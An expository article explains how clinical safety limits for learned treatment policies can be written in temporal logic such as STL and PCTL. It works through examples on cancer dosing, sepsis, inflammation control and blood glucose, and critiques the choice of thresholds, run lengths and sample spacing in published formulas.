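# Temporal-logic safety requirements for learned treatment policies, and what held-out tests can show

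## Learned treatment policies and why they need timed safety requirements

A treatment policy is a rule that turns a patient's measurements into the next dose or action. Clinicians have always followed such rules. More recently, researchers have used computers to find them, by training a program on simulated patients or old hospital records until its choices earn a high score. A high score does not guarantee safe treatment, and clinicians' idea of safety often involves time limits, such as how long an infection may last or how soon a drug must start to work. Some researchers therefore write safety requirements in temporal logic, a family of formal languages that computer scientists first developed for checking programs. In such a language, the requirement "bacteria must never persist above this level for more than 15 hours" has one exact meaning, and a computer can check whether a simulated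 patient meets it.

### Policies, closed loops and virtual patients

A treatment policy can be a simple rule. In a pilot trial for metastatic prostate cancer, clinicians paused the drug abiraterone once a patient's PSA (a blood marker that tracks tumour size) had fallen below half its starting value, and resumed it once PSA had climbed back. The drug suppresses only the sensitive cancer cells, and once those are gone, the resistant cells grow without competition. A pause lets the sensitive cells recover and compete with the resistant ones. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, call this rule AT50 and note that the median time to progression more than doubled compared with patients on continuous treatment, although only 17 patients took part.

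*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) defines the simplest kind of policy as a function from the current observation to an action. AT50 needs slightly more than that, because the right action between its two thresholds depends on whether the patient is already on the drug.

A treatment policy works in a closed loop, in which each action changes the patient, the change shows up in the next measurement, and that measurement goes back into the policy. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices that run such a loop automatically. Examples include insulin pumps that respond to blood glucose, and some anaesthesia machines and ventilators. *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (FDA, 2023) lists their parts as a sensor, a control algorithm and an actuator that delivers the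 drug or the energy. In this guidance, FDA warns manufacturers that the response to a dose differs between patients and within the same patient over time. The guidance contains no specific recommendations on machine learning, and FDA asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with the agency.

A learned controller is a policy whose rule comes from training, whether it runs as software in a pump or as a circuit of molecules. The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over the whole course of treatment. Many early actions are bad, and *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) points out that this exploration would expose patients to risks that nobody could justify outside a formal trial.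 Researchers therefore use old records or simulation instead. The paper reviews 50 healthcare studies in which policies were learned from records. Three tested the result in a prospective human trial, two in a simulated environment, and the other 45 only on historical data.

Simulation needs a patient model, meaning equations or transition probabilities that stand in for the patient's body. Xie and colleagues use two differential equations, one for sensitive cancer cells and one for resistant ones. A virtual patient is a model with its parameters and starting state fixed, which here takes four numbers: the initial count of each cell type, the strength of competition between them, and a growth factor. Virtual patients take very little effort to generate. Xie and colleagues started from fits to 32 real patients, varied the initial cell counts at random, and trained on 512 new virtual patients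 in each of 2,000 updates, just over a million in total.

Other patient models use probabilities. Gross uses one that other researchers built from about 17,000 intensive-care records of sepsis, the runaway response to infection that leads to organ failure. It lists a finite set of clinical states and, for each state and treatment, the probability of moving to every other state. A policy picks up the faults of the model it was trained on, whatever form that model takes. The review *Medical world models* (2026) notes that a learned simulator reduces the need for unsafe exploration but can amplify bias if it is wrong.

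### Why a high reward is not a safety requirement

For the prostate cancer policies, the reward is the number of months before the tumour progresses, and training raises its average over the population. Across 1,000 virtual patients, AT50 gave a mean of 29.58 progression-free months, against 15.81 for continuous treatment. But Xie and colleagues also compared each virtual patient's outcomes under the two treatments, and 28.4% of patients progressed more than three months sooner under AT50. The harm fell mostly on patients whose tumours had few resistant cells. In the third of the population with the smallest share of resistant cells, 39.9% progressed more than three months sooner.

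The trained policy did far better, with a mean of 50.35 months, and harmed only 0.2% of patients. The reward did not ensure this combination of a high mean and little harm, because it contained no penalty for leaving a patient worse off than standard care would. Adding random errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings lowered the mean to 32.96 months and raised the share of harmed patients to 14.4%.

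A reward based on mean bacterial load can miss a long infection in one patient, as an invented example shows. Ten virtual patients each pick up an infection, and a simulation follows them for 120 hours. A patient's bacterial load is 10 units while infected and zero afterwards. Under policy A, every patient clears the infection in 12 hours. Under policy B, nine patients clear it in 4 hours and the tenth stays infected for 84. Both policies produce 120 infected patient-hours out of 1,200, so the mean load is 1 unit under each and the reward cannot distinguish them. If policy B cleared each of the nine shorter infections in 3 hours instead of 4, its mean load would drop to 0.925 and training would prefer it. Policy A meets a requirement that no patient carry bacteria for more than 15 consecutive hours, but policy B violates it for the tenth patient.

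Adding a penalty for long infections to the reward helps, but gains elsewhere can still outweigh a finite penalty. With an extra penalty of 0.05 units for its one long infection, the improved policy B still wins, 0.975 against 1. A larger penalty would reverse the order here, but someone would have to choose a size that also gives the right answer in cases nobody has thought of yet. Under a requirement, no gain elsewhere can make up for a long infection. However, a requirement does not rank the policies that pass. A policy that clears every infection in 2 hours and one that clears every infection in 14 hours both satisfy the 15-hour limit. In practice, one usually wants a requirement to rule policies out and some measure of benefit to choose among the rest.

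Averaging over time hides harm, just as averaging over patients does. Hospital records have irregular timestamps, and researchers often group the measurements into fixed windows before training and take the mean of each. Frost and colleagues found that this hid many episodes of low and high blood glucose in real intensive-care patients on insulin. A patient who has both a severe low and a high within the same four hours can have a mean that looks stable.

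Depending on how the reward is defined, a trained policy can also score well by doing the wrong thing. Xie and colleagues tried a second definition of progression, from earlier work, which counts tumour growth only while the patient is on the drug and so ignores growth during a pause. Under this definition, their trained policies scored 53.79 months, the same as a rule that withholds the drug whenever it is allowed to.

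Some benchmarks now report benefit and safety separately. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulates sepsis patients and reports both a score for organ failure (lower is better) and the share of time that blood lactate stays below a danger level of 4 mmol/L. For policies trained on groups of similar patients, letting the policy choose when to intervene improved the average organ-failure score slightly, from 7.23 to 7.16, but reduced the safe share of time from 91.45% to 88.37%. Both differences are small next to the spread between patients, so this is weak evidence of a real conflict between benefit and safety, but it does show why a single score would be inadequate. The lactate figure is itself a total, so it cannot distinguish ten consecutive dangerous hours from ten separate ones. Setting a limit on how long each dangerous period may last requires a language that can refer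 to stretches of time.

### Temporal logic in plain words

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic in 1977 to reason about the order of events while a program runs. Its two most useful words are "always", which means that a condition holds at every moment, and "eventually", which means that it holds at some moment. In *Computational Modeling, Formal Analysis, and Tools for Systems Biology*, Bartocci and Lió (2016) give biological examples of the standard patterns. A safety property has the form "always"; for example, the number of bone-degrading cells always stays below a certain level. A stability property nests the two words as "eventually always"; for example, skin-cell growth eventually reaches a steady level and remains there.

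This logic describes the order of events but not how much time passes between them. "The bacteria are eventually gone" is true of a patient who clears them overnight and of one who takes a month. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time intervals to the operators, and its basic statements are inequalities about real-valued quantities, such as a concentration or a blood pressure. An STL formula applies to a trace, the record over time of the quantities in a single run. The result is a yes or no, along with a number called robustness that measures by how much the trace satisfies or violates the formula.

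*Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) shows how naturally a care plan fits this form. Its example patient takes blood-pressure pills at 07:00 and 21:00. The plan requires every scheduled reading to lie between 110 and 140 mmHg, which is an "always" requirement. It also requires each pill to produce a measurable fall in pressure between one and three hours later, which is an "eventually" requirement with a time interval. Some of the plan fits less well. A separate counter outside the logic tracks the five daily readings, and on a live patient, a violation of the second rule can't be declared until three hours after the pill. The system is a design with an illustrative one-day trace, so it shows how to translate a care plan into temporal logic, but not whether the monitor would help on a ward.

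Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) is a temporal logic for models with transition probabilities. Its statements set bounds on how likely a sequence of events is, such as "the probability of eventually reaching survival is at least 0.8". Gross gives a toy sepsis model with two treatments available in the first state. One leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate state with probability 0.7, from which the patient survives with probability 0.8. The probability of eventual survival is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, so the statement is true under this treatment. The other treatment leads to death with probability 0.6 and otherwise to the same intermediate state, so the probability of survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

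An STL formula applies to one run of one patient, and a single bad hour can be enough to violate it, whereas a PCTL formula applies to the whole model and can be true even though some runs end in death. An average also tolerates some bad outcomes, but a PCTL formula explicitly limits their share.

### A molecular controller for chronic inflammation

*STL-based Optimization of Biomolecular Neural Networks for Regression and Control* (Palanques-Tost, Krasowski and colleagues, 2025) applies STL to a treatment problem with two competing harms, infection and the tissue damage caused by inflammation. Its patient model, adapted from *Predicting Experimental Sepsis Survival with a Mathematical Model of Acute Inflammation* (Barber, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021), tracks bacteria, pro-inflammatory proteins, anti-inflammatory proteins and a marker of tissue damage. In chronic inflammation, the pro-inflammatory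 proteins stay high and keep damaging tissue. Anti-inflammatory proteins lower them, but this weakens the defence against infection, because the pro-inflammatory proteins also fight the bacteria, at a rate that varies between virtual patients.

The controller is a biomolecular neural network, a neural network whose computing elements are chemical reactions. So far it exists only as equations. This one has a single element, or perceptron, which takes the levels of bacteria and damage as inputs and whose output raises the anti-inflammatory proteins. Two molecular species, Z1 and Z2, make up the perceptron. The inputs drive the production of both, and whenever the two meet they inactivate each other. Write v1 and v2 for the production rates, each a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The concentrations z1 and z2 then follow

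dz1/dt = v1 − γ·z1·z2 − β·z1

dz2/dt = v2 − γ·z1·z2 − β·z2

where γ is the rate of mutual inactivation and β the rate of natural decay. Subtract the second line from the first and the γ terms cancel, so for steady inputs the difference z1 − z2 settles at (v1 − v2)/β. The authors set γ to 1,000 and β to 1. With inactivation that fast the two species can hardly coexist, and the output z1 ends up close to the difference when it is positive and close to zero otherwise.

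The circuit can subtract even though neither a chemical production rate nor the weights can be negative. If damage mainly drives Z1 and bacteria mainly drive Z2, the output rises with damage and shuts off during an infection, which is roughly what the problem requires.

Palanques-Tost and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with three simulations of the same virtual patient, who catches a bacterial infection partway through. With no controller, inflammation persists and tissue damage builds up. With the trained circuit but its bacterial input fixed at zero, damage falls but the infection does not clear. The complete circuit lets inflammation rise until the bacteria are gone, then suppresses it. The second simulation shows that this circuit relies on its bacterial sensor, but not that every controller would need one, because the researchers switched the sensor off after training and did not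 train a second circuit without it.

The requirement has one part for each harm. Tissue damage must eventually fall below a limit and stay there, and bacteria must never remain above a threshold for more than 15 hours. Constantly suppressing inflammation would favour the first part at the expense of the second. The 15-hour limit gives the controller flexibility by permitting an infection, and the inflammation that fights it, for a limited time.

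Getting from that English sentence to a justified claim about the controller takes several steps. Someone has to write the sentence as a formula, then check that the formula rejects the traces a clinician would reject. This check should come before training, because a controller trained on a faulty formula can pass every later test of that formula. The trained controller then has to be tested on virtual patients that were not used in training. Palanques-Tost and colleagues got as far as this test and reported a high pass rate, but they describe their evaluation as "purely empirical", without theoretical guarantees. The next steps are to work out what a pass rate on finitely many simulated patients implies about all the others, and to try to prove that the controller meets the requirement for every patient in a stated range. Even a successful proof would apply only to the model's equations,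 so the last step is to find out how well those equations describe a real patient.

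## Writing a clinical limit as a formula

A clinician might state a limit in a short phrase, such as "never infected for more than 15 hours at a stretch." Writing it in STL takes a small grammar and careful wording, because several limits that sound alike in English have different formulas and are met by different patients.

### Predicates and timed operators

The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality about the quantities in a trace at one moment. If B is the bacterial load, "B > 0.1" is a predicate. The words "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates in the usual way. Three temporal operators then refer to other moments, over an interval [a, b] that starts counting from the current time t:

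- always[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- eventually[a,b] φ is true at t if φ is true at one or more moments from t + a to t + b.
- φ until[a,b] ψ is true at t if ψ is true at some moment from t + a to t + b, and φ is true at every moment before that.

Here φ and ψ stand for any formula, so the operators can nest. An interval with no upper end, [0,∞), runs to the end of the trace. Papers usually print "always" as □ or G and "eventually" as ◇ or F. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at time 0.

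*Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses an even smaller grammar, building STL from only predicates, "not", "and" and "until". "Eventually φ" is short for "true until φ", and "always φ" is short for "not eventually not φ".

Some medical work uses a close relative, metric temporal logic, which has the same timed operators. Xu, Wu and Topcu (2021), in *Control strategies for COVID-19 epidemic with vaccination, shield immunity and quarantine*, give this example for a whole population:

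always[0,100] (x1 ≤ 0.01) and eventually[40,60] (x2 ≥ 6)

Time is in days, and x1 and x2 are the numbers of deaths and recovered people, in millions. The formula means that deaths never exceed 10,000 over the next 100 days, and that the number of recovered people is at least 6 million on at least one day between day 40 and day 60. The formula doesn't include units, so whoever writes it has to state them alongside.

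### The bounded-duration pattern

Palanques-Tost and colleagues write the infection limit for their inflammation controller as a prohibition:

not eventually[0,∞) always[0,15] (B > 0.1)

The inner part, always[0,15] (B > 0.1), is true at any moment that begins 15 hours of uninterrupted infection. The outer part rules out any such moment. Two rules turn this into a positive statement: "not eventually φ" means the same as "always not φ", and "not always φ" means the same as "eventually not φ". Moving the "not" inwards one step at a time gives

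always[0,∞) not always[0,15] (B > 0.1)

always[0,∞) eventually[0,15] not (B > 0.1)

always[0,∞) eventually[0,15] (B ≤ 0.1)

The last line means that, from any moment, the load is at or below 0.1 at some point within the next 15 hours. If the load changes continuously, no unbroken stretch above 0.1 can last longer than 15 hours. A stretch of exactly 15 hours is allowed because the load is back at 0.1 when the 15 hours end.

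The same researchers use the positive form directly in another experiment, where a molecular circuit has to signal an imbalance between two proteins that govern cell death. The circuit's error must drop below 0.1 at least once in every 9-hour window, so the circuit does not have to respond to brief fluctuations.

The pattern's weakness, which is easy to see in the positive form, is that one moment at or below the threshold restarts the time limit. A patient whose load dips to 0.09 for a few minutes every 14 hours could stay infected indefinitely without violating the formula.

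A faulty reading can also restart the clock. In *Signal Convolution Logic*, Silvetti, Nenzi and colleagues (2018) measured how noise affects an "eventually" formula in simulated patients with diabetes. The formula "blood glucose falls to a given level at some moment in the day" gave the same result on noisy and clean traces in only 56% of 2,000 samples. When they changed the formula to require the low level for at least 3% of the day, its result on noisy traces matched the original formula's result on clean traces in 78%.

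### Limits that sound alike

The table compares the bounded-duration pattern with four limits that a hurried reader might confuse with it. The four patients are invented. The onset of each patient's first infection is t0, and no patient has further infections after the last one listed.

| Limit | One 12 h infection | Two 5 h infections, a day apart | Five 14 h infections, 1 h apart | One 40 h infection |
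|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling: always (B ≤ 0.1) | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Bounded duration: always eventually[0,15] (B ≤ 0.1) | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| Cleared for good within 15 h of onset: eventually[t0,t0+15] always (B ≤ 0.1) | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| Eventually stays below: eventually always (B ≤ 0.1) | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| At most 15 h above the threshold in total | passes | passes | fails | fails |

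A hard ceiling is useless here because every infected patient violates it immediately. The form used for the tissue-damage requirement, "eventually stays below", has no deadline.

The deadline and the bounded-duration pattern differ only when an infection returns. One might try to write the deadline as "whenever the load is above 0.1, it is back at or below 0.1 within 15 hours":

always (if B > 0.1 then eventually[0,15] (B ≤ 0.1))

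But this is the bounded-duration pattern again, because when the load is already at or below 0.1, the "eventually" is true immediately and the "if" adds nothing. To rule out relapses, the formula needs a second "always" inside the "eventually", as in the table, or a minimum clear period such as always[0,24] (B ≤ 0.1).

The last row has no formula because STL has no operator that adds up time. One remedy is to add a clock to the patient model, a variable c that starts at zero, grows by one per hour while B > 0.1 and stays constant otherwise. The limit is then an ordinary upper bound, always (c ≤ 15). Chen and colleagues instead extend the language with a cumulative-time operator, which is true if a condition holds for at least a stated amount of time within an interval. They argue that plain STL can't express such limits at all. That is right in practice, although for a fixed number of readings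 a formula could in principle list every forbidden combination. A day of readings at five-minute intervals has 288 readings, and a formula that forbids any 12 from being low would have to list more than 10^20 combinations.

### Computing robustness by hand

A few rules determine the robustness of a formula:

- For a predicate, robustness is the margin: c − x for "x ≤ c", and x − c for "x ≥ c".
- "Not" reverses the sign.
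- "And" takes the minimum of its parts, and "always" takes the minimum over its interval.
- "Or" takes the maximum of its parts, and "eventually" takes the maximum over its interval.

The minimum suits "and" because one failed part makes the whole statement false. It also suits "always", which joins the condition at every time point with "and". "Eventually" joins them with "or", so one success is enough.

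In this worked example, a patient's infection starts with a load of 407, the value used in Palanques-Tost and colleagues' illustrative simulations. The later readings are invented.

| Hours since infection | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load B | 407 | 90 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Margin 0.1 − B | −406.9 | −89.9 | −11.9 | −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

The inner operator, eventually[0,15], takes the best margin in each 15-hour window. The window starting at hour 0 contains the first four readings, whose best margin is −0.5. The best margin is 0.05 in the window from hour 5 to hour 20 and 0.1 in the window from hour 10 to hour 25. If the load stays at zero from then on, every later window also has a best margin of 0.1. The outer "always" takes the worst of these values, so the robustness is −0.5 and the clause fails.

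Now suppose the reading at hour 15 is 0.08 instead of 0.6. The best margin in the first window becomes 0.02, the later windows are unchanged, and the clause passes by 0.02.

This result depends on whether a window includes its final moment. *Uncertainty-Aware Signal Temporal Logic Inference* (Baharisangari, Gaglione and colleagues, 2021) defines intervals that exclude it. Under that convention, the first window leaves out the reading at hour 15, so its best margin is −11.9 and the same patient fails.

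Whether a robustness of exactly zero satisfies a formula is also a matter of convention. When the load is exactly 0.1, "B ≤ 0.1" is true and "B > 0.1" is false, yet both have a robustness of zero. Palanques-Tost and colleagues count a formula as satisfied only if its robustness is above zero. *Learning-enabled Parameter Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems from Signal Temporal Logic* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, counts zero as satisfied. Exact zeros are rare in real-valued data, but anyone comparing pass rates between two programs should check that both use the same convention.

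Cameron, Fainekos and colleagues describe robustness in *Towards a Verified Artificial Pancreas* as the radius of a tube around the trace. Any trace that stays inside the tube gets the same verdict. A robustness of 0.02 therefore means that an error of less than 0.02 in every reading could not turn this pass into a failure.

Robustness measures distance in the units of the quantity, which can mislead when the clinical concern is time. The failing patient above was only slightly late, since the load was below the threshold by hour 20. A patient whose load stayed at 0.6 forever would have the same robustness, because the best margin in every window would also be −0.5.

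Silvetti and colleagues found a similar effect when they searched simulated days for the worst violation of "glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL". On the day with the lowest STL robustness, glucose fell as far as 13 mg/dL below the limit and spent 189 minutes below it. When they searched with a formula about the share of time below the limit, they found a day when glucose fell at most 11 mg/dL below it but stayed below for 309 minutes. The first day is worse by ordinary robustness because its low was deeper, although the low on the second day lasted two hours longer.

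### Combining limits with different scales

The bacterial load B cannot be negative, so the margin 0.1 − B is at most 0.1. The infection clause's robustness comes from taking minimums and maximums of such margins, so it is also at most 0.1, however quickly the controller clears the infection. The damage clause requires tissue damage D to stay below 150, so its robustness can reach 150.

Palanques-Tost and colleagues join the two clauses with "and", so the combined robustness is the smaller of the two margins. Suppose two patients both clear their bacteria completely within every window, but damage settles at 149 in one and 10 in the other. Their damage margins are 1 and 140, yet the combined robustness is 0.1 for both, because that is the bacteria margin. Once both clauses hold, damage affects the result only if it lies between 149.9 and 150.

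One violation can also hide another. If damage settles at 170 and the infection clause fails by 0.5, the combined robustness is −20, which doesn't show the infection. If bacteria persist at 407, the infection clause contributes −406.9 and hides the excess damage.

The cause is the definition of robustness, which Silvetti and colleagues give as the largest shift one can apply to all the predicates' margins at once without changing the verdict. This definition treats a shift of 0.1 the same for bacteria, where it is the entire permitted range, as for damage, where it is negligible.

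Normalisation removes the mismatch by dividing each margin by a reference amount before combining them. The simplest choice is the threshold itself:

- infection margin: (0.1 − B) / 0.1
- damage margin: (150 − D) / 150

Both now have a maximum of 1. The patient with damage of 149 gets a combined robustness of about 0.007, and the one with damage of 10 gets about 0.93. In the worked example, the failure changes from −0.5 to −5 and the pass from 0.02 to 0.2. Dividing a value by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so every patient who passed before still passes.

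Choosing the reference amounts is a clinical judgement, though. Dividing by the threshold scores a bacterial load of 0.2 the same as tissue damage of 300, because each is double its limit. It also gives a load of 407 a margin of about −4,069, which is far larger in size than the margin for any plausible excess tissue damage. A logarithmic margin, log10(0.1/B), would shrink that to about −3.6, but B would need a minimum value above zero because the logarithm is undefined when B is zero. Another option is to divide by each sensor's measurement error, so that a robustness of 2 means "two sensor errors away from the limit".

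This matters when someone uses robustness to train or rank controllers, but not when they only need a pass or fail result. For a ranking, the simplest remedy is to report the robustness of each clause separately.

### Published limits for blood glucose

Some of the most detailed clinical formulas are for diabetes, because engineers have long tested the control software of the artificial pancreas, a device that links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. *Model-Based Falsification of an Artificial Pancreas Control System*, by Sankaranarayanan, Kumar and colleagues, gives the medical background. The ideal range for blood glucose is 70 to 180 mg/dL. Below 70, a patient risks coma or death. Persistent levels above 180 damage the eyes, kidneys, heart and blood vessels over the long term. In the short term, levels above 300 can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

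With G for glucose in mg/dL, the most direct translation is a floor and a ceiling together, as in *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019):

always (G ≥ 70 and G ≤ 180)

This is probably too strict as a test of a controller. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues point out that unexpected actions by the user can always push glucose out of range. Cameron and colleagues use a narrower formula for a controller that runs overnight:

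always[100,700] (G ≥ 70)

Time is in minutes from 7 pm, so the floor applies from 8:40 pm to 6:40 am. The controller switches on between 7:40 and 8 pm, which leaves it at least 40 minutes to act before the floor takes effect. In the scenarios, the sensor can also be wrong by up to 20 mg/dL in either direction. If the formula were evaluated on the sensor's readings, a lowest reading of 75 would satisfy it with a robustness of 5, but the patient's true glucose could have been as low as 55.

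Two of the questions that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues want verification to answer are about duration. They ask whether a patient can remain below the range for longer than 3 hours, or above it for longer than 5. Both fit the bounded-duration pattern, again in minutes:

always eventually[0,180] (G ≥ 70)

always eventually[0,300] (G ≤ 180)

Chen and colleagues limit total time instead. A patient must spend less than 4% of a 24-hour day below 70, less than 25% above 180, and at least 70% in range. The limit for high glucose is therefore 360 minutes. One of their simulated days has high periods of 170, 130 and 80 minutes, which total 380 and so exceed the limit. The same day would satisfy the 5-hour formula because its longest high period is under 3 hours. Conversely, a single high period of 330 minutes in a day otherwise in range would violate the 5-hour formula but stay within the 360-minute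 total.

The gap between the two kinds of limit is wider for low glucose. The total allowance is four per cent of a day, or just under 58 minutes. A patient who spends two and a half hours below 70 every night satisfies the 3-hour formula but uses more than twice that allowance.

A requirement can also apply to what the controller does. Silvetti and colleagues give the rule that the pump must deliver no insulin while glucose is low, with I for the rate of delivery:

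always[0,24 h] (if G ≤ 70 then I ≤ 0)

Glucose could still fall even if a controller always followed this rule, because insulin given earlier stays active for 4 to 6 hours, according to Sankaranarayanan and colleagues. The rule would be a poor substitute for a limit on glucose itself, but it has the advantage that the controller alone determines whether the pump stops.

### Who chooses the threshold and the duration

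These diabetes papers all use 70 as the lower limit, and most use 180 as the upper one, although Cameron and colleagues aim for 150 by early morning. These limits are based on medical evidence about what happens to patients outside the range, so an engineer can take them from clinical practice.

The papers agree much less on how long a patient may stay outside the range. For glucose above 180, Chen and colleagues allow up to 6 hours a day in total, and Sankaranarayanan and colleagues consider 5 hours without a break. Silvetti and colleagues describe more than 3 hours a day as unhealthy, but one of their formulas allows only 5% of the day, or 72 minutes. Some of these limits illustrate a method and are not clinical recommendations. Still, two engineers who relied on different papers could end up with limits that differ by a factor of five.

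Software can also infer a formula from data. The method of Baharisangari and colleagues searches for an STL formula that separates traces labelled as desired from those labelled as undesired. This is helpful when clinicians can recognise a bad trace but can't state a rule. The resulting threshold is only as well supported as the labels, which depend on the labeller's judgement.

Palanques-Tost and colleagues chose all three numbers for the inflammation controller themselves (15 hours, a bacterial threshold of 0.1 and a damage limit of 150) and give no clinical or experimental source for them. This is reasonable in a demonstration of a training method, but it means that a controller that satisfies the formula has met a limit that no clinician has endorsed.

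A clinician asked to endorse the limit would have to consider the threshold and the duration together. The load must halve about 12 times to fall from 407 to 0.1, which means halving roughly every 75 minutes to clear the infection in 15 hours, if the decline is steady. At the same rate, the load would fall to 1 in about 11 hours. A limit of 11 hours above 1 is therefore about as demanding for this patient as a limit of 15 hours above 0.1, and raising the threshold tenfold without shortening the duration would give the controller about four extra hours. Justifying either pair of numbers would require data on how patients fare after infections of different lengths, and a way to convert the model's units of bacteria into something a laboratory can measure.

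## Checking that the formula asks for what was meant

The way to find mistakes in a formula is to look for traces that pass but that a clinician would reject, or the reverse. Such traces are easy to construct for the inflammation controller, and they expose problems with the formula's limits, the simulation length, the sample spacing and the choice of virtual patients.

### A damage clause without a deadline or a ceiling

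With D for tissue damage, Palanques-Tost and colleagues write the damage clause as

eventually[0,∞) always[0,∞) (D < 150)

The clause doesn't limit how high damage rises, or how long it stays high, before it settles below 150. If damage jumps to 600 at the start of an 800-hour simulation, stays there for 720 hours and then falls to 100, the patient satisfies the clause with the same robustness as a patient whose damage was 100 throughout.

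The same researchers did set a deadline in another experiment, where the error of a molecular sensor has to fall below 0.1 by time 5 and stay there. Beaudin and colleagues combine a deadline with a ceiling in a model of enzyme activity:

always[0,20] (x4 ≤ 4.5) and eventually[0,10] always (|x3 − 0.55| ≤ 0.1)

Here x4 may never exceed 4.5 during the 20-second run, and x3 has to come within 0.1 of its target in the first 10 seconds and remain there. (Their full formula sets a similar target for another quantity, x2.)

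### What "eventually always" means when a simulation ends

Every simulation stops at some point, and this changes the meaning of the damage clause. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, point out that on a finite trace, "eventually always P" is true exactly when P holds at the last sample. The proof takes two lines:

- If P holds at the last sample, then P holds from that sample to the end, so "eventually always P" is true.
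- If P holds from some sample to the end, that stretch includes the last sample, so P holds there.

Robustness likewise reduces to 150 minus the damage at the last sample. A patient whose damage keeps swinging between 100 and 200 would pass or fail depending on when the simulation stops.

On a finite trace, "always eventually P" reduces to the same condition. The two formulas differ on an infinite trace, where the swinging patient would satisfy "always eventually" but not "eventually always". De Giacomo and Vardi conclude that nesting the two words directly is not meaningful on finite traces. Nesting them becomes meaningful again with a condition in between, as in "always, if ψ then eventually φ". *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) gives an example from peer review, in which the last time point is the deadline for reviewers to evaluate their submissions. The end of a simulation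 acts as a similar deadline for the damage clause, but nobody chose it on medical grounds.

The bounded-duration pattern avoids this because its inner "eventually" has a time limit, but it has a smaller problem at the end of the run. Under the definitions in Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, a window that extends past the end keeps only the part inside the run. The last window then contains a single sample, and an infection that began two hours before the end violates a 15-hour limit. To prevent this in an 800-hour run, the outer "always" can stop 15 hours early:

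always[0,785] eventually[0,15] (B ≤ 0.1)

In *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems*, Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2026) give a rule for the length of run a formula needs. For nested operators, the rule adds the upper ends of the intervals, which here gives 785 + 15 = 800 hours. A shorter run can leave the verdict uncertain, but it is sometimes enough. For example, "eventually[0,100] P" is already true if P holds at time 2.

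With an interval of [0,∞), the required run length is infinite. A finite run can still show that a patient violates the infection limit, but it can't show that the patient never will. It also can't show whether the original damage clause is satisfied or violated, because damage could rise or fall after the simulation stops.

### A repaired damage clause

A better clause would have a ceiling, a deadline and a permitted duration for later rises in damage. With invented numbers, and time in hours from the start of an 800-hour run, it could be

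always[0,800] (D ≤ 300) and always[48,776] eventually[0,24] (D < 150)

The first half of the formula sets the ceiling on damage. The second half requires damage to be below 150 at some point between hours 48 and 72, the earliest window. After that, damage may never stay at or above 150 for more than 24 hours continuously. Starting the outer interval at hour 72 is an easy mistake that would move the deadline to hour 96, when the first window would then close.

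The formula includes the permitted duration because the simulated infection arrives at time 200, and the controller then has to let inflammation rise. A clause requiring damage to stay below 150 at every moment after the deadline could penalise the controller for fighting the infection.

| Damage over the 800 hours | Original clause | Repaired clause |
|---|---|---|
| 600 for 720 h, then 100 | passes | fails |
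| 200 for 60 h, then 100 | passes | passes |
| 100, except for 20 h at 250 during the infection | passes | passes |
| Switches between 100 and 200 every 30 h, ending at 100 | passes | fails |
| 100 until hour 790, then 180 | fails | passes |

Whether the last patient should pass is a matter of judgement, because damage has been high for only ten hours when the run stops. The patient has not yet broken the 24-hour limit but might have broken it if the run had continued. A longer simulation would be more useful here than another change to the formula.

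### Samples fifty units apart

Palanques-Tost and colleagues list time points for these simulations every 50 units from 0 to 800. They do not explain how the infection clause's 15-hour window applies to samples 50 units apart. The clause's meaning depends on whether 15 is a number of hours or a number of sample steps.

Suppose it stands for hours, and the time points are in hours too. Each window then contains only the sample it starts from, because the next sample comes 50 hours later. "Above 0.1 for 15 hours" reduces to "above 0.1 at this sample", so the clause requires a load of at most 0.1 at every sample. At hour 200 the load equals the starting dose of bacteria, so every infected patient fails. This is hard to reconcile with the high pass rate in the paper. The program may have recorded the sample at hour 200 just before the bacteria arrived. The clause would then require a load of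 at most 0.1 at hour 250 and at every later sample, and an infection of 49 hours would pass.

The 15 could also mean 15 sample steps. Fainekos and Pappas note that when a program handles a signal as a bare list of samples, the time limits in a formula are measured in samples, not hours. Palanques-Tost and colleagues take their robustness calculation from STLCG, an earlier method that assumes evenly spaced samples, according to *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025). This makes the sample-step reading plausible but does not confirm it.

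Fifteen steps of 50 units cover 750 units, nearly the whole run. Only two complete windows fit, starting at times 0 and 50, and both include samples from before the infection, when there are no bacteria. If the program checks only complete windows, no patient can fail the clause. If it also checks windows that the end of the run cuts short, the clause reduces to "the load is at most 0.1 at time 800", by the same argument as for the damage clause. A patient could then be infected for almost 600 units and still pass. The whole requirement would depend only on the damage and the bacterial load at the last sample.

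The grid may be a misprint, because the samples in the paper's other two experiments are 1 and 0.5 units apart. The published version, in the proceedings of the 2025 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control (pages 3276 to 3281), or any released code could settle the question. Until someone settles it, the reported pass rate is weak evidence that infections in these simulations end within 15 hours.

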